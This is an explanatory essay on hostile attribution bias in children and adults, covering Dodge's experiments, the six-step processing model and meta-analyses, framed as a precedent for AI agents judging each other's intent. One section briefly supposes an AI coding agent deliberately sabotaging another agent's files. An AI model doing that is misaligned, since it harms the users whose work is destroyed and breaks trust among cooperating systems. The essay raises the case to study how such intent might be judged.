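# Human hostile attribution bias and over-detection of agency as precedents for AI

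## What the two biases are and why they might matter for AI

When a ball hits a child in the back on a playground, the child has to work out whether the thrower meant it. Psychologists call this an intent attribution, a judgment about whether an act was deliberate and what the person wanted to achieve by it. Some people, especially aggressive children, are quicker than others to conclude that the thrower meant it. Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to judge, more often than the evidence warrants, that someone who caused harm in an unclear situation meant to cause it. Psychologists have studied it since about 1980, and Dodge (2024) reports in *Children's Defensive Mindset* that more than 400 studies have repeated his early findings.

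A separate body of work in cognitive science concerns agency detection, the judgment that a being with goals caused something, as opposed to chance or physical forces. This judgment comes before any judgment about hostility. If a child is hit by a ball, turns round and sees nobody, the ball may have rolled off a roof, or somebody may have thrown it and ducked. A number of cognitive scientists have claimed that humans detect agency far too readily. Their usual explanation is evolutionary. An ancestor who mistook wind in the grass for a predator lost a few seconds, while one who mistook a predator for wind could be killed. A related proposal, the intentionality bias, covers cases where the agent is in plain view. It holds that people assume by default that any human act is deliberate, and consider that it was an accident only if they make some effort to look for another explanation.

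Both lines of research are relevant to AI because developers now run AI systems as agents, sometimes in large teams, that work on the same files and exchange messages. Sooner or later an agent will find that another has damaged its work without explanation, and it will have to judge whether the damage was deliberate, much as children do in studies of hostile attribution bias.

### The ball as a test item

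The ball story comes from a real instrument, the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Home Interview With Child* (2022). The interviewer asks the child to imagine playing catch with a kid named Todd or Jessica, turning around, and feeling the ball land hard in the middle of the back. Why did Todd do it? The interviewer codes the answer as accident or hostile, then asks what the child would do about it, on a scale that runs from nothing, through asking why, up to retaliation. A short story of this kind, which a participant interprets as if it had happened to them, is a vignette. The act in it is an ambiguous provocation: it harms someone and could be either accidental or deliberate. (Some researchers stage a real provocation instead, as Dodge did in 1980 with a damaged puzzle.)

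Only four of the interview's eight stories fit that description, though. In the other four, children refuse to let the child join them or don't answer a hello. Saying "no, you can't play" is deliberate, so someone who gives a hostile answer there is judging the reason for the act, which is somewhat different from deciding that a bump was on purpose.

Rains (2002), in *Home Interview with Child*, reported only a small difference between ordinary and high-risk children when the interview was used in Fast Track, a large American project to prevent behaviour problems in aggressive children. Children of kindergarten age from an ordinary sample gave hostile explanations 60% of the time, and children at high risk of such problems did so 65% of the time. On the ball story alone, the two groups' average codes were almost the same, at 1.43 and 1.42, where 1 stands for accident and 2 for hostile. The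 raw rates also depend heavily on the stories and the coding. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, which used four other stories with young children, coders classed only 15% of answers as hostile and 58% as benign.

Researchers usually express such results as effect sizes. The measure d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Rains's difference of five percentage points, with a standard deviation of nearly thirty, gives a d of about 0.18, which most psychologists would call small. The measure r is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In an example Dodge gives from boys' play groups, a boy's tendency to see hostile intent correlated at r = .20 with how often he showed reactive aggression, meaning angry retaliation against a perceived provocation. The correlation with proactive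 aggression, which is planned and serves to gain something, was .05, too weak to distinguish from zero. Even the correlation of .20 means that differences in attribution account for only about 4% of the differences in reactive aggression.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The claim about aggressive children concerns differences between people, so a researcher can test it by telling the same story to two groups and comparing their answers. What the character in the story really intended doesn't matter. In Dodge's early vignette work, aggressive boys saw hostile intent in 25% of provocations and nonaggressive boys in 17%. Dodge correctly describes the aggressive group as 50% more likely to make a hostile attribution, but even those boys did not see hostile intent in three quarters of the provocations.

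The claim about humans in general is that people get the answer wrong in a consistent direction. Researchers cannot establish this by comparing groups; they need cases where they know the truth, such as a film of moving geometric shapes, which have no intentions.

Either claim could be true without the other. Everyone might see too much intention, with aggressive children no worse than the rest, or most people might judge intention well and a minority badly. Seeing intention is also different from seeing malice. A child who thinks Todd threw the ball on purpose to get his friend's attention is attributing a friendly intention. Some theorists do connect the two claims. Dodge (2006), in *Translational science in action*, proposed that hostile attributions are universal and that children learn benign ones through socialization. On that model, an aggressive child has failed to outgrow a bias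 that all children start with. The model needs its own evidence, which a difference between two groups of schoolboys does not provide.

### When a high rate of hostile judgments is a bias

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average value and the true value, as the psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) explain. They complain that many social psychologists call judgments biased without clearly stating what an unbiased judgment would be. The complaint applies with some force to studies that use vignettes. To know whether a child sees hostility too often, researchers would have to know how often it is there and how strong the evidence for it was in the particular case.

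Bayes' rule keeps those two matters apart. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how likely an observer thinks hostility is before seeing the evidence in a case. The odds are the probability that the harm was deliberate divided by the probability that it was not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the harm was deliberate divided by the probability of the same evidence if the harm was an accident. The posterior is how likely the observer should think hostility is after seeing the evidence.

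Suppose two children see Todd throw a ball that hits someone in the back. One thinks that 20% of such hits are deliberate, and the other thinks 60% are. Both then see Todd wince and clap a hand to his mouth. They assume this reaction is four times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate throw, so the likelihood ratio for a deliberate throw is 1/4.

| | Trusting observer | Wary observer |
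|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of intent | 20% | 60% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 3 to 2 |
| Odds after multiplying by 1/4 | 1 to 16 | 3 to 8 |
| Posterior probability of intent | about 6% | about 27% |

Both observers updated correctly, and they still disagree. The wary one's odds were six times the trusting one's before the wince and are six times as high after it. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would bring them to about 1.5% and 9%. They do converge, but only as fast as evidence arrives, and there isn't much of it on a playground. With a sufficiently lopsided prior, convergence can take more or less forever. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* argues that Americans who went on believing that the 2020 presidential election was rigged, while courts threw out one lawsuit after another, may have been following Bayes' rule from a strongly skewed prior.

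The example assumes that both children give the wince the same weight, but the wary child may give it less. If Todd says "sorry, it slipped", a child who already suspects him has some reason to think he is lying. *Reasoning about climate change* argues more generally that when people are unsure how reliable a source is, it can be rational for them to doubt the source that contradicts what they already believe. Someone with a hostile prior can therefore discount the evidence that ought to correct it without making a logical error.

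A bias could lie in the prior. If one in five such hits on this playground is deliberate, the wary child's prior is too high, even if the child reasons from it correctly. If three in five are deliberate, the trusting child's prior is too low. Dodge reports that children in Jinan, China, attributed hostile intent to 17% of provocations in a set of vignettes, and children in Zarqa, Jordan, to 54%. Those figures don't show which children were biased, because nobody counted the real provocations in either city. The same problem may arise within a single classroom. According to the University of Delaware's *Children's Aggression in Dyadic Peer Relationships*, earlier research found that peers tend to attribute hostile intent to aggressive boys. A boy whose classmates expect hostility from him may well be shoved deliberately more often than most, in which case part of his suspicion is accurate.

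The error could also be in the updating. Imagine a third child who starts at 20%, sees the wince and ignores it. This child stays at 20%, below the wary child's 27%, but is the only one of the three who made a reasoning error. Judging the two only by a count of hostile answers would wrongly make the wary child look like the worse reasoner.

Experiments that follow a person's judgments over many rounds can separate the prior from the updating. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* (Barnby, Bell and colleagues, 2020) did this for paranoia, the unwarranted belief that others intend harm. Participants played a game in which a partner decided how to split a sum of money. After each split, they rated how far the partner was motivated by a wish to harm them and how far by self-interest. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to each person's ratings,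 with one number for the starting belief in harmful intent and another for how uninformative the person took each split to be. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis, 2022) used a later version with 693 people, in which the partner switched from fair to unfair, or the reverse, halfway through. More paranoid people began with stronger priors on harmful intent, and their ratings of it shifted less after the change. The associations were small, and paranoia is not the same as hostile attribution bias, but the design separately measures the prior and the updating, which a single vignette score combines.

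People also have to act on these probabilities. Hahn and Harris describe the standard treatment, signal detection theory, which considers a person's ability to tell deliberate from accidental harm separately from their threshold for calling harm deliberate. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a real attack is three times as bad as making a false accusation, an observer does best on average by treating an act as hostile whenever the probability that it was hostile exceeds 25%. The wary child at 27% would then be right to be on guard, even though an accident is still much more likely.

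Dodge's description of aggressive children looks rather like a low threshold. He writes that they are better than most at spotting hostile intentions from minimal cues but have difficulty recognizing benign ones. *Was it meant to be mean?* tested a different possibility in children aged 3 to 7: that they lack the skill to infer intentions, and so judge an act as mean if it hurt. A low threshold and a missing skill can produce identical answers to the ball story, but they would probably need different remedies.

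### How an AI agent could come to have such a bias

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Developers can also run it as an agent that takes actions through tools. Its training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers and acts. They may train it on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, or on its success at tasks.

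The most obvious way for a model to acquire a hostile attribution bias is from human text. If people see more intention than there is, their novels, court reports and complaints about neighbours presumably reflect it. Even where each writer judged fairly, the text may overrepresent hostile acts, because people seldom write about an accidental bump in a corridor. A model could learn from such text to overestimate how often humans mean harm, and then apply that estimate to software.

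Training on human feedback could also create a bias in either direction, since raters might reward vigilance or prefer charitable answers. There is already some evidence of excess charity. Wu and Shi (2026) report in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that language models credit a whistleblower with more benevolent and fewer malevolent motives than humans do. An AI agent could therefore be biased toward charity rather than hostility and mistake sabotage for an accident, which could be harmful.

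An agent might also acquire the bias from its own dealings with other agents, either because developers train it on those encounters or because it keeps a record of them and consults it later. The Bayesian distinction between an accurate prior and a bias matters most in this case. An agent that expects to be cheated because it has met many cheats holds a prior that was accurate where it formed. The prior becomes a bias if the agent moves to a place where cheats are rare and doesn't revise it, or if the agent stops dealing with anyone it suspects and so never gets the evidence that would lead it to revise the prior.

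Suppose a coding agent finds that another agent has deleted a file it was working on. The other agent may have run a routine clean-up, followed an instruction from its own user, or deliberately sabotaged the work. There is no settled figure for how often each of these happens, and the other agent's explanation may not be reliable. Psychologists have studied how people judge intentions in similar situations for more than four decades, including where hostile expectations come from and whether training can reduce them. It is unclear which of their findings also apply to AI agents that must judge one another's intentions.

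## The damaged puzzle experiment and the six-step model of aggression

Kenneth Dodge, an American psychologist, began to study hostile attributions after one of his treatments failed. According to a prominent theory in the 1970s, aggressive children could not see a situation from another person's position. As a graduate student, Dodge tested the theory on aggressive 12-year-old boys whose classmates rejected them. He trained some of the boys by using video cameras to show them what other children saw during real encounters, and gave the rest no such training. At the end of the school year, the training had made no difference to the boys' behaviour. Dodge writes that he then wanted to understand how such boys thought before he tried to treat them again.

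### The damaged puzzle

For his next study, reported in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980), Dodge recruited boys aged 7 to 12. Half were chronically aggressive, according to both their teachers and their classmates, and half were well adjusted and not aggressive. Each boy came to the laboratory alone and worked on a puzzle, competing for a prize against a boy he didn't know who was supposedly in the next room. During a break halfway through, he rested in a lounge and heard over an intercom what seemed to be his rival walking into the puzzle room and looking at his puzzle. He was actually hearing one of three recordings, chosen at random.

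In every version, the rival remarks that the boy has got a lot done. In the hostile version, the rival adds that he doesn't want the boy to win and is going to mess the puzzle up, and then there is a crash. In the benign version, he decides to help, puts in a piece, and after the crash protests that he didn't mean to drop it. In the ambiguous version, the boy hears only a pause and a crash after the remark. Whichever version he heard, the boy ended up with a wrecked puzzle and no chance of the prize. The experimenter then left him alone in another room with a half-finished puzzle, supposedly the rival's, and secretly filmed what he did.

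| What the boy overheard | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Nonaggressive boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous intent | 20% | 7% |
| Benign intent | 0% | 0% |

The benign and hostile conditions count against some simple explanations of the aggressive boys' behaviour. If these boys just enjoyed wrecking things, or could not restrain themselves after losing a prize, some of them should have attacked the puzzle of a rival who had only tried to help, but none did. If they could not understand intentions, they should have treated the helpful rival and the spiteful one alike. Aggressive and non-aggressive boys followed much the same rule when the recording told them what the rival intended, and differed mainly when they had to work out the intention themselves.

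Dodge describes the aggressive boys in the ambiguous condition as responding as if the rival had been hostile. That is an overstatement, since only 20% of them retaliated, compared with 47% in the hostile condition, and most left the puzzle alone. The groups may also have been very small. All the percentages fit groups of 15 boys, of whom 7, 6, 3 and 1 retaliated, which would make the difference in the ambiguous condition three boys against one. If four boys in thirty retaliate regardless of their aggressiveness, a split at least that uneven will occur about 60% of the time. The design was ingenious, but this one comparison is weak evidence of a difference between aggressive boys and the others.

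The camera also recorded only what the boys did. An aggressive boy might have thought sabotage no more likely than other boys did but needed less certainty to retaliate, so Dodge had to ask the boys what they believed.

### What boys believed about their classmates

In the accompanying story study, boys imagined a classmate doing something like spilling milk on their lap and explained why he had done it. Aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17%. The boys said they would retaliate 60% of the time when they thought the classmate meant harm and 26% when they thought it was an accident. Dodge found no sign that perceived intent had less bearing on the aggressive boys' responses, as he had suspected it might if they were just disorganized.

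The stories named real classmates, some of whom were known to be aggressive. Boys were more likely to see hostility in what these classmates did, which is reasonable if such boys do more harm on purpose. But the aggressive boys made more hostile attributions than their peers about both aggressive and non-aggressive classmates, so knowing better who was dangerous doesn't fully explain the difference. The gap between the groups was also wider among older boys. That fits Dodge's later proposal that most children gradually learn to make benign attributions and aggressive children don't, but it would fit equally well if aggressive boys had accumulated more bad experiences by the age of 11.

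Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo coined the term "hostile attribution bias" in 1980, after they showed photographs of people to aggressive boys aged 10 to 16. Some of the boys consistently saw hostility in the photographs, even where the cues were benign. This is a more serious error than the one Dodge reported, because his aggressive boys showed complete restraint when the rival was clearly friendly.

Later experiments suggest that aggressive children do misread some fairly clear cues, but only as more hostile than they are. In 1986 Dodge and three colleagues showed children films of provocations in which the actor's intention was hostile, helpful or accidental. Nonaggressive children were better at recognizing helpful intentions, and aggressive children were better at recognizing hostile ones. A low threshold for calling an act hostile would produce this pattern. The same team then had a child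 actor knock over each child's puzzle in an ambiguous way. Children who had seen more hostility in the films were more likely to retaliate, a link between belief and behaviour that the 1980 experiment lacked. Dodge and Somberg's *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys* (1987) found that the bias became stronger when the boys were under threat.

### Six steps from a cue to a response

Deciding that somebody meant harm is one step between a provocation and a child's reaction. Dodge published a model of the sequence in 1986, and he and Nicki Crick revised it in *A review and reformulation of social information-processing mechanisms in children's social adjustment* (1994). In the revised model, a child encodes cues, interprets them, chooses a goal, finds possible responses, evaluates them and acts.

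Suppose a boy called Owen reaches across a lunch table and knocks a carton of milk into the lap of the child opposite. This happens to two children, Sam and Leo, who notice the same things but interpret them differently.

**Encoding** is the step at which a child attends to some cues and misses others, since nobody can take in everything. Sam and Leo both notice the carton tipping, the cold milk and a half-smile on Owen's face. Real children already differ at this step. In a 1987 study that Dodge describes, boys aged 4 and 5 had to press a button whenever a red light came on, while puppets on the same screen either fought or shared. The boys who slowed down most during the fighting were also the most physically aggressive on the playground. In *Behavior Segmentation by Boys as a Function of Aggressiveness and Prior Information*, boys watched a film of two children playing tag and marked where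 one action ended and the next began. More and less aggressive boys did this differently only when the researchers had not told them whether the two children were friends or disliked each other. As with the puzzle, the difference appeared when information was missing.

**Interpretation.** Sam takes the half-smile for embarrassment and decides that Owen was clumsy, while Leo takes it for a smirk and decides that Owen did it on purpose. In the model, they differ because each draws on a store of past experience, which Crick and Dodge called the data base. *Victimization experiences and the stabilization of victim sensitivity* describes this as general social knowledge, such as expectations about relationships, ideas about oneself and scripts for how people behave. The store holds each event as the child understood it at the time, so it is not an accurate record of the past. Leo's may include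 memories of several boys who smirked and, as far as he could tell, had acted on purpose. The store influences all six steps, and the outcome of each encounter is added to it.

**Choosing a goal.** Sam wants to get dry and finish his lunch, while Leo wants to make sure that Owen never does it again. Dodge's recent version of the model puts emotion at this step too, and he has physiological evidence for it. Children's heart rates jumped when they watched a film in which somebody bumped a child in the back. The heart rates of aggressive children, especially boys, rose further and took longer to settle.

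**Finding responses.** Sam thinks of laughing it off or asking for napkins, while Leo thinks of an insult and a shove. Children who came up with more aggressive responses in an interview were more likely to react aggressively when a child actor provoked them in the laboratory.

**Evaluating responses.** Reid Fontaine and Dodge proposed in 2006 that a child (not necessarily consciously) considers the likely consequences of a response, multiplies how strongly he expects each one by how much he values it, and adds up the results:

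acceptability of a response = sum of (expectancy × value) over its consequences

The child carries out a response if its total exceeds some minimum. Here are invented numbers for shoving Owen, with the minimum at zero:

| Consequence of the shove | Value to both boys | Sam's expectancy | Leo's expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen won't do this to me again | +5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A teacher punishes me | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
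| Total | | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Sam and Leo care equally about deterring Owen and are equally worried about the teacher. Leo finds the shove acceptable only because he thinks Owen is a deliberate attacker who can be deterred. Sam thinks Owen was clumsy, so he sees little to gain from a shove that wouldn't make Owen more careful.

**Acting.** Sam asks Owen to pass the napkins, and Leo shoves him. Acting also takes some skill. When interviewers asked children to act out a calm request for a toy that another child had taken, aggressive children did it less competently. So even if Leo had chosen to protest politely, he might have done it poorly.

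A third child could agree with Leo about Owen and still not shove him. Dodge and his colleagues found that depressed children made hostile attributions much as aggressive children did, but thought retaliation was a bad idea and would be hard for them to carry out. They tended to assume they had brought the provocation on themselves, and judged it best to withdraw. An observer who saw only their behaviour would not know they had the bias.

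It is less clear that the steps are separate. In several samples, the measure of each step helped predict children's aggression even after accounting for the other steps, which suggests that each contributes something. But the measures also correlate with one another. In 2022 Dodge and several colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from the Fast Track project. In the model, four of the steps were distinct but all reflected one general factor, and a second sample gave similar results. Dodge now thinks that a single "defensive mindset", which a child builds up over a lifetime, drives all the steps. The model's good fit doesn't establish that the mindset causes the steps. If he is right, though, there can't be many pairs of children like Sam and Leo, who start to differ only at the second step.

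### Reactive and proactive aggression

People are often aggressive without being provoked. A boy may take a smaller child's lunch money without believing that the child wronged him first. Psychologists argued for decades about whether such cases were typical. Leonard Berkowitz held that aggression is an angry reaction to frustration, while Albert Bandura held that people learn it from others and use it to get what they want. Most researchers now accept that Berkowitz was right about reactive aggression and Bandura about proactive aggression.

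In 1987, Dodge and John Coie tested whether the hostile bias is linked to only one of the two kinds of aggression, reactive or proactive. They wrote a questionnaire for teachers to rate both kinds, and used the ratings to select boys who were mainly reactive, mainly proactive or both, along with two nonaggressive groups. The boys watched films of ambiguous provocations and imagined being the victim. The reactive boys, including those who were also proactive, were about twice as likely as the others to attribute hostile intent. The mainly proactive boys did not show the bias.

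The researchers then filmed boys playing together for 45 minutes a day on five days, and counted 551 instances of reactive aggression and 1,866 of proactive aggression. These sessions produced the correlations of .20 and .05 with hostile attribution given earlier. The first is statistically significant and the second isn't, but this doesn't show that the two correlations differ from each other. *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression* (1996) tested the same prediction with 624 children aged 9 to 12, and Dodge counts it among dozens of studies that have confirmed the prediction.

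*Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Children and Adolescents* links reactive aggression to weaknesses in encoding and interpreting cues. Proactively aggressive children differ at later steps of the six-step model. They care more about getting what they want than about the relationship, and they expect aggression to work. For example, a boy who takes another child's lunch money may understand his victim's intentions correctly.

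The connection between hostile attribution and reactive aggression is partly a matter of definition. If reactive aggression means retaliating against a perceived provocation, a child has to perceive a provocation to show it. The definition can't explain the whole result, because teachers rated the boys' aggression while the boys interpreted the films. Anger probably connects hostile attribution to reactive aggression. Hubbard, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Links between observational measures of children’s emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression*, cite evidence that hostile attributions and anger occur together in real time, and that the combination predicts reactive but not proactive aggression.

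Their own study supports the distinction in observed behaviour, though it did not measure attributions. They gave pairs of 9-year-olds frustrating tasks, such as looking for the key to a box on a key ring that didn't include it, and coded the children's emotions second by second. A year later the same 158 children played computer games against virtual peers. On at least some of the measures, children who showed more reactive aggression in the games had shown more anger and anxiety during the tasks, and also more happiness. Those who showed more proactive aggression had more often looked neutral.

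### Bullies and children with callous traits

Many researchers expected to find the hostile bias in bully-victims, who bully others and are also bullied, but not in bullies who aren't bullied themselves. This follows if the bias belongs to reactive aggression, because bully-victims supposedly lash out at perceived threats, while other bullies use aggression to get their way.

*Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* tested this with Dutch children aged 4 to 9 and found nearly the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, bullies averaged 0.45 for hostile attributions, while bully-victims and uninvolved children both averaged 0.29. The difference may well have been due to chance, since there were only 31 bullies and it was no longer significant without three children who had the highest possible score. Teachers rated bullies and bully-victims as similar in both reactive and proactive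 motives. The study found 249 times as much support for the hypothesis that bullies and bully-victims share the same psychological processes as for the hypothesis that they don't, but that analysis left out one of the five measures. With all five included, neither hypothesis did better than a model that made no prediction.

Another result of the study is harder to reconcile with the theory. Across all 283 children, hostile attributions had almost no correlation with either reactive motives (.02) or proactive motives (.03). The children's young age may partly explain this, as may two of the four stories, in which the child is kept out of a game or has a toy taken, since these acts are hard to do by accident. Still, the expected association with reactive motives did not appear even though the study used a questionnaire designed to separate the two motives.

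Callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of empathy and guilt, offer another test. If the aggression of children with these traits is cold and calculating, they should not show much hostile bias. The findings conflict. One study found more of the bias in boys with conduct problems but without callous traits, another found more in boys with both, and a third found no difference.

Hartmann, Ueno and Schwenck (2020), in *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, compared 25 children who had conduct problems and callous traits, 25 who had conduct problems without callous traits, and 50 typically developing children. Their average hostile attribution scores were 5.9, 5.8 and 5.5 respectively, and did not differ significantly. Among the children with callous traits, boys scored higher than girls, but there were only seven girls,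 and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. The groups were small enough that the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The study is also an imperfect test of the theory, because children with callous traits often show reactive aggression too, and Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much each group showed.

### How far the two kinds overlap

Reactive and proactive aggression correlate at about .70 on the usual questionnaires, according to a meta-analysis by Polman and colleagues, so a child who scores high on one will probably score high on the other. Some critics doubt that reactively and proactively aggressive children are two separate groups.

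Part of the overlap comes from the wording of the questions. A teacher asked whether a child "hits when angry" and whether he "hits for fun" is likely to rate any child who hits a lot highly on both. Polman and colleagues therefore designed a questionnaire that first asks how often a child does something and then separately asks why. Van Dijk, Hubbard and colleagues (2021), in *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?*, used it with 228 Dutch schoolchildren aged 10 to 13, and the correlation between the two motives disappeared. They classed 58% of the children as mainly reactive, 24% as mainly proactive and 18% as mixed. But in the younger children of the bullying study, the same questionnaire still gave a correlation of .43.

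Mainly proactive children are harder to find among those with serious problems. Van Dijk and colleagues also studied a clinical sample of boys aged 8 to 13, in which a model with a proactive group fitted hardly better than one without it, and one of three measures of fit favoured the simpler model. Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela (2022), in *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach*, studied 231 juvenile offenders and 321 other adolescents. They could distinguish reactive from proactive aggression but found no mainly proactive group. Both samples contained a group with little aggression, a moderately reactive group, and a mixed group with the most severe problems. *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children* reported a similar division among ordinary children.

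It therefore seems safer to apply the distinction to acts than to children. The hostile bias could explain why a boy in the mixed group shoves Owen over the milk, but not why he takes somebody's lunch money the same afternoon.

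## How strong the link is: vignettes, pooled studies and nine countries

Almost everything psychologists know about the link between hostile attribution and aggression comes from children's answers to made-up stories. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) pooled four decades of studies. About 98% of the results came from stories, and only three results came from encounters with a real child. The apparent strength of the link may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers tell the stories and score the answers.

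### Scoring a child's answer

In one of the four stories in *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, another child ruins the participant's drawing, and the interviewer asks why. Coders classed "he was jealous of my drawing" as hostile and "I was sitting too close to her arm" as benign. For the 37% of answers that weren't clearly either, the interviewer then asked whether the other child had tried to ruin the drawing or hadn't been paying attention.

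A choice of answers is easier to score, but it suggests a hostile explanation to children who might not have thought of one. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a Brazilian study, just over two thirds of 4-year-olds gave hostile answers. The researchers suspected that their closed question, about whether the character was mean, had raised the figure. At age 6 or 7, the children who had given hostile answers were no more aggressive than the others. Open questions, however, require a child to have the words to describe an accident.

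Other researchers give children more options. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support* used six stories with four explanations each, two benign and two hostile, and a child's score was the share of hostile choices. In *Capturing mechanisms of change*, children rated from 1 to 10 whether the other boy intended to be mean and whether he did it to bother them. A child who thinks malice is possible but unlikely can report that with a rating, but in a forced choice would be recorded as having seen an accident.

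Researchers usually check such measures with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when children who give a hostile answer to one story tend to do so for the others. Alpha was .74 to .78 for the four-option version and .83 for the ratings. Verhoef and colleagues could find an alpha for only 97 of their 219 results, and those ranged from .37 to .94. A high alpha doesn't guarantee that the stories measure what they should, because a bored child who answers "mean" every time is also consistent.

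### The questionnaire for adults

Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) developed the best-known adult version, the *Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (AIHQ), originally to study paranoia. They wrote 25 short stories about unpleasant events and asked 200 students to rate each from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional). They kept the five with the highest averages (6.25 to 6.55) as intentional items, the five with the lowest (1.31 to 2.22) as accidental items, and the five closest to the midpoint of 4 as ambiguous items. In one of the ambiguous stories, you walk past some teenagers at a mall and hear them start to laugh.

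An average of 4 could mean that every student was unsure, or that half were confident the act was deliberate and half were equally confident it wasn't. Either way, the label "ambiguous" is based on what students thought of the story, since there is no fact about what the teenagers intended.

Respondents write down why the other person acted that way, then rate whether it was on purpose, how angry they would feel and how much they would blame the person. Finally they write what they would do. Two raters score the written answers from 1 to 5 for hostility and aggression. A second sample of 322 students produced these averages:

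| | Accidental items | Ambiguous items | Intentional items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame (average of the three ratings) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Hostility of the written explanation | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Aggressiveness of the written response | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The three kinds of item help to distinguish errors. Someone who expects hostility but still responds to evidence should score high mainly on the ambiguous items, whereas someone who disregards evidence should also see malice in the accidental ones. In this sample, the ambiguous items had the most consistent relationship with paranoia. Combs and colleagues merged the intent, anger and blame ratings into one blame score because they correlated above .70. This makes the blame score less helpful, since a high score could come from someone who is certain that the teenagers are laughing at her or from someone who is just easily angered, and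 those are different steps in the six-step model.

Written answers show what people imagined, but scoring them takes time and trained raters. The raters in the 2007 study agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above .90. In a later study of adults with and without traumatic brain injuries, agreement was .80 for hostility and .73 for aggression. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, fine-tuned two language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large, on half of the answers from the brain-injury study and tested them on the other half. The models' scores aligned with the human scores for all three kinds of item, and fine-tuning brought them closer. The models' scores also reproduced the known differences between the brain-injured and uninjured groups, and the fine-tuned models worked on answers from a separate student sample.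 This should make open answers practical in large studies, although a model trained on a few raters' scores will presumably also learn those raters' quirks.

### Voices, noise blasts and live encounters

A story gives people time to think that they wouldn't have if someone actually shoved them. Lyu and colleagues report that researchers have tried to make the situations more lifelike with methods including audio recordings, films and virtual reality.

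van den Berg and Lansu (2020), in *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, had 14-year-old drama students record nine comments in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone of voice. Some comments were kind ("nice new shoes"), some nasty and some ambiguous ("you are so special"). Then 881 Dutch adolescents each heard nine recordings and rated the speaker's intention from mean to friendly, while their classmates reported who was aggressive. More aggressive adolescents gave more hostile ratings to ambiguous recordings, and also to those in which both the words and the tone were negative. These associations appeared in girls but not in boys, which is odd given how much of the earlier research was about boys.

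The strength of the link also depends on how researchers measure aggression. Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, asked 67 adults how well words such as "inconsiderate" or "accidental" fitted ambiguous sentences. Those who preferred the hostile words described themselves as more aggressive. But when 53 of them chose how loud a noise to blast at a supposed opponent, attention to angry faces was the general predictor of harsher blasts. Hostile interpretation predicted them only in combination with that attention, and only when the opponent was very provocative. The sample was small, but questionnaires may overstate the link if some people describe both themselves and others in harsh terms.

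### What the pooled studies found

*Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior* (Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues, 2002) combined 41 studies of children and found an average effect of d = 0.35. The 2019 analysis covered 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). It includes nearly all of the earlier 41 studies, so it is not an independent replication. Still, about three quarters of its results were new, and they can't have been much weaker on average than the old ones, or the overall figure would have dropped further.

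Of the 219 results, 186 were in the expected direction. Sampling error accounted for only 24% of the variation among the results, and differences between studies accounted for 69%. The pooled figure therefore averages studies that found a strong link with studies that found none.

Verhoef and colleagues also checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The 16 results from unpublished studies were larger than the published ones (0.54 against 0.31). But small studies with negative results were scarcer than small studies with large positive results, which is a typical sign of missing research. They suggest this is because clinical studies tend to be small and to find bigger effects, which is plausible. There is little doubt that some link exists, but its exact size is uncertain.

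These are the averages for some of the subgroups:

| Sample or method | d | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary children | 0.27 | 126 |
| Unusually aggressive children not referred for treatment | 0.39 | 65 |
| Children referred for treatment | 0.48 | 28 |
| Children selected as both aggressive and rejected by peers | 0.61 | 17 |
| Child reads the stories | 0.44 | 30 |
| Child hears the stories | 0.36 | 82 |
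| Child watches films | 0.23 | 35 |
| Live encounter with a real peer | 1.33 | 3 |

The figure for live encounters would change our estimate of how strong the link is if more studies confirmed it, but it comes from two studies with 57 children in total. Both studies selected unusually aggressive children, which tends to produce a larger d than sampling a whole classroom.

Verhoef and colleagues think the link gets stronger as a situation becomes more emotionally involving, but the rest of their data don't really support that. Films ought to be more involving than a printed story, yet the link was significantly weaker for films. In the one study where children raced cars on a computer against a supposed peer, the effect was 0.36, about the same as for spoken stories. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that blocking a rival may just seem like part of the game. Live encounters may bring out the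 bias, but researchers need to run many more studies that use them.

Effects were also larger in studies with more reliable measures of attribution. Whether the provoker was a stranger, a friend or an enemy made no detectable difference, although only four results involved enemies. In the 2002 analysis, the link was stronger at ages 8 to 12 and in studies that did not control for intelligence, but neither pattern reappeared in 2019.

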